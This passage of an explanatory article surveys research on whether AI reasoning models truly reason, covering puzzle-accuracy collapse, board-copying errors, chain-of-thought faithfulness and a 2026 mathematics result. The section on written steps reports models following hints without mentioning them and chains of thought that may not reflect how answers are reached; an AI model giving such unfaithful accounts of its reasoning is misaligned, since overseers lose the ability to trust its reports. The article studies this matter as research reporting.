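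Their interpretation of the fall in accuracy is weak. They define the collapse threshold as the size at which accuracy drops fastest, and any falling curve has such a point. They also expect real reasoning to fail gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly. Yet their paper includes the independent-error formula for Tower of Hanoi, which predicts that a small, constant error rate will cause a sharp fall in accuracy. Even so, the study is evidence that GPT-5 Pro and its contemporaries still had the problem, though it can't test Bubeck's claim about GPT-5.5.

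Pushkin and Abbé (2026), whose paper *LEAD* lists Apple as one of their two affiliations, investigated the cause further. They gave o4-mini and GPT-5.2 the solution strategy but no tools, and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current board. In Checker Jumping, both models got most steps right almost every time but failed a few steps more than half the time. The usual mistake was miscopying the board. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini tended to drop one from a long run of reds, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long run of blues.

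That largely explains why Apple's instructions didn't help with Checker Jumping, since a model can identify the right move and still miscount the row. It explains less about Tower of Hanoi, where most of o4-mini's errors were wrong moves.

Taking a majority vote among repeated attempts didn't fix the hard steps, because the model kept making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé did better by having the models predict eight moves at a time from neighbouring positions and combining the predictions. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves each. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so the difficulty doesn't seem to be built into the puzzle. But an outside program had to divide up the work and count the votes, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 could solve the puzzles unaided.

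### Whether the written steps do the work

Mirzadeh's argument relies partly on reading the models' "thoughts", which assumes that a chain of thought accurately reflects how a model reaches its answer. Several researchers who spoke to Quanta doubt that. If they are right, a chain of thought is weak evidence of whether a model reasons, however muddled or tidy it is.

Kambhampati calls chains of thought "mumblings" and compares them to muttering to jog one's memory. In his view, a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. The extra text makes the model more likely to produce a string resembling the worked solutions it trained on. On this account, Apple found the length beyond which the imitation breaks down, and newer models have extended that length without necessarily learning the algorithm.

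He has some evidence. In 2025, his group replaced a model's correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't decline. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, strings of dots could replace readable steps. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps open reasoning models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer, though the rest may have mattered. Quanta's interviewees also accept that findings from smaller, open models may not apply to the latest products.

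Pavel Izmailov, who has worked as a researcher at New York University and as a member of Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought. He puts the chances at "not very high". His doubt is consistent with how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, with no reward for sound steps. It is also consistent with experiments in which models followed a hint without mentioning it, such as the one by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic that *Reasoning for No Reason* describes.

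Melanie Mitchell at the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model found the rule the designers intended, and a shortcut may fail on the next puzzle. Mitchell doesn't dispute that reasoning models work better than ordinary ones, but she wants them to reach the right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them when their answers are hard to check.

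### New results in mathematics

In June 2025, Marcus approvingly quoted a software engineer who called language models "decent solvers of already solved problems". That description is now out of date, because in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Bubeck told Quanta that the model did this in its own chain of thought without Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He also said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought, but the company released a rewritten summary, so outsiders can't tell how closely the original steps led to the proof.

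Other systems rely on conventional software. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, uses Lean, and Kambhampati thinks this kind of outside checking is one straightforward reason the best systems work. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 problems.

If reasoning means solving hard problems, the unit distance result shows that the model can reason, because there was no finished solution for it to retrieve. Kambhampati could still say that the model combined familiar pieces, but if that can solve a famous open problem, calling it retrieval no longer reveals much about what a model can't do.

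A correct proof is weaker evidence of reliability, because one success doesn't show how often the model fails on similar problems. When Lean checks the steps, a model can also keep trying until one passes, whereas the models Apple tested had to get every move right without feedback. A correct proof doesn't bear on faithfulness at all, since mathematicians can check it without knowing how the model found it.

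Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Solving a famous problem once doesn't show that kind of reliability. METR found weaker results on work that requires judgment, so success in mathematics doesn't guarantee equal success elsewhere.
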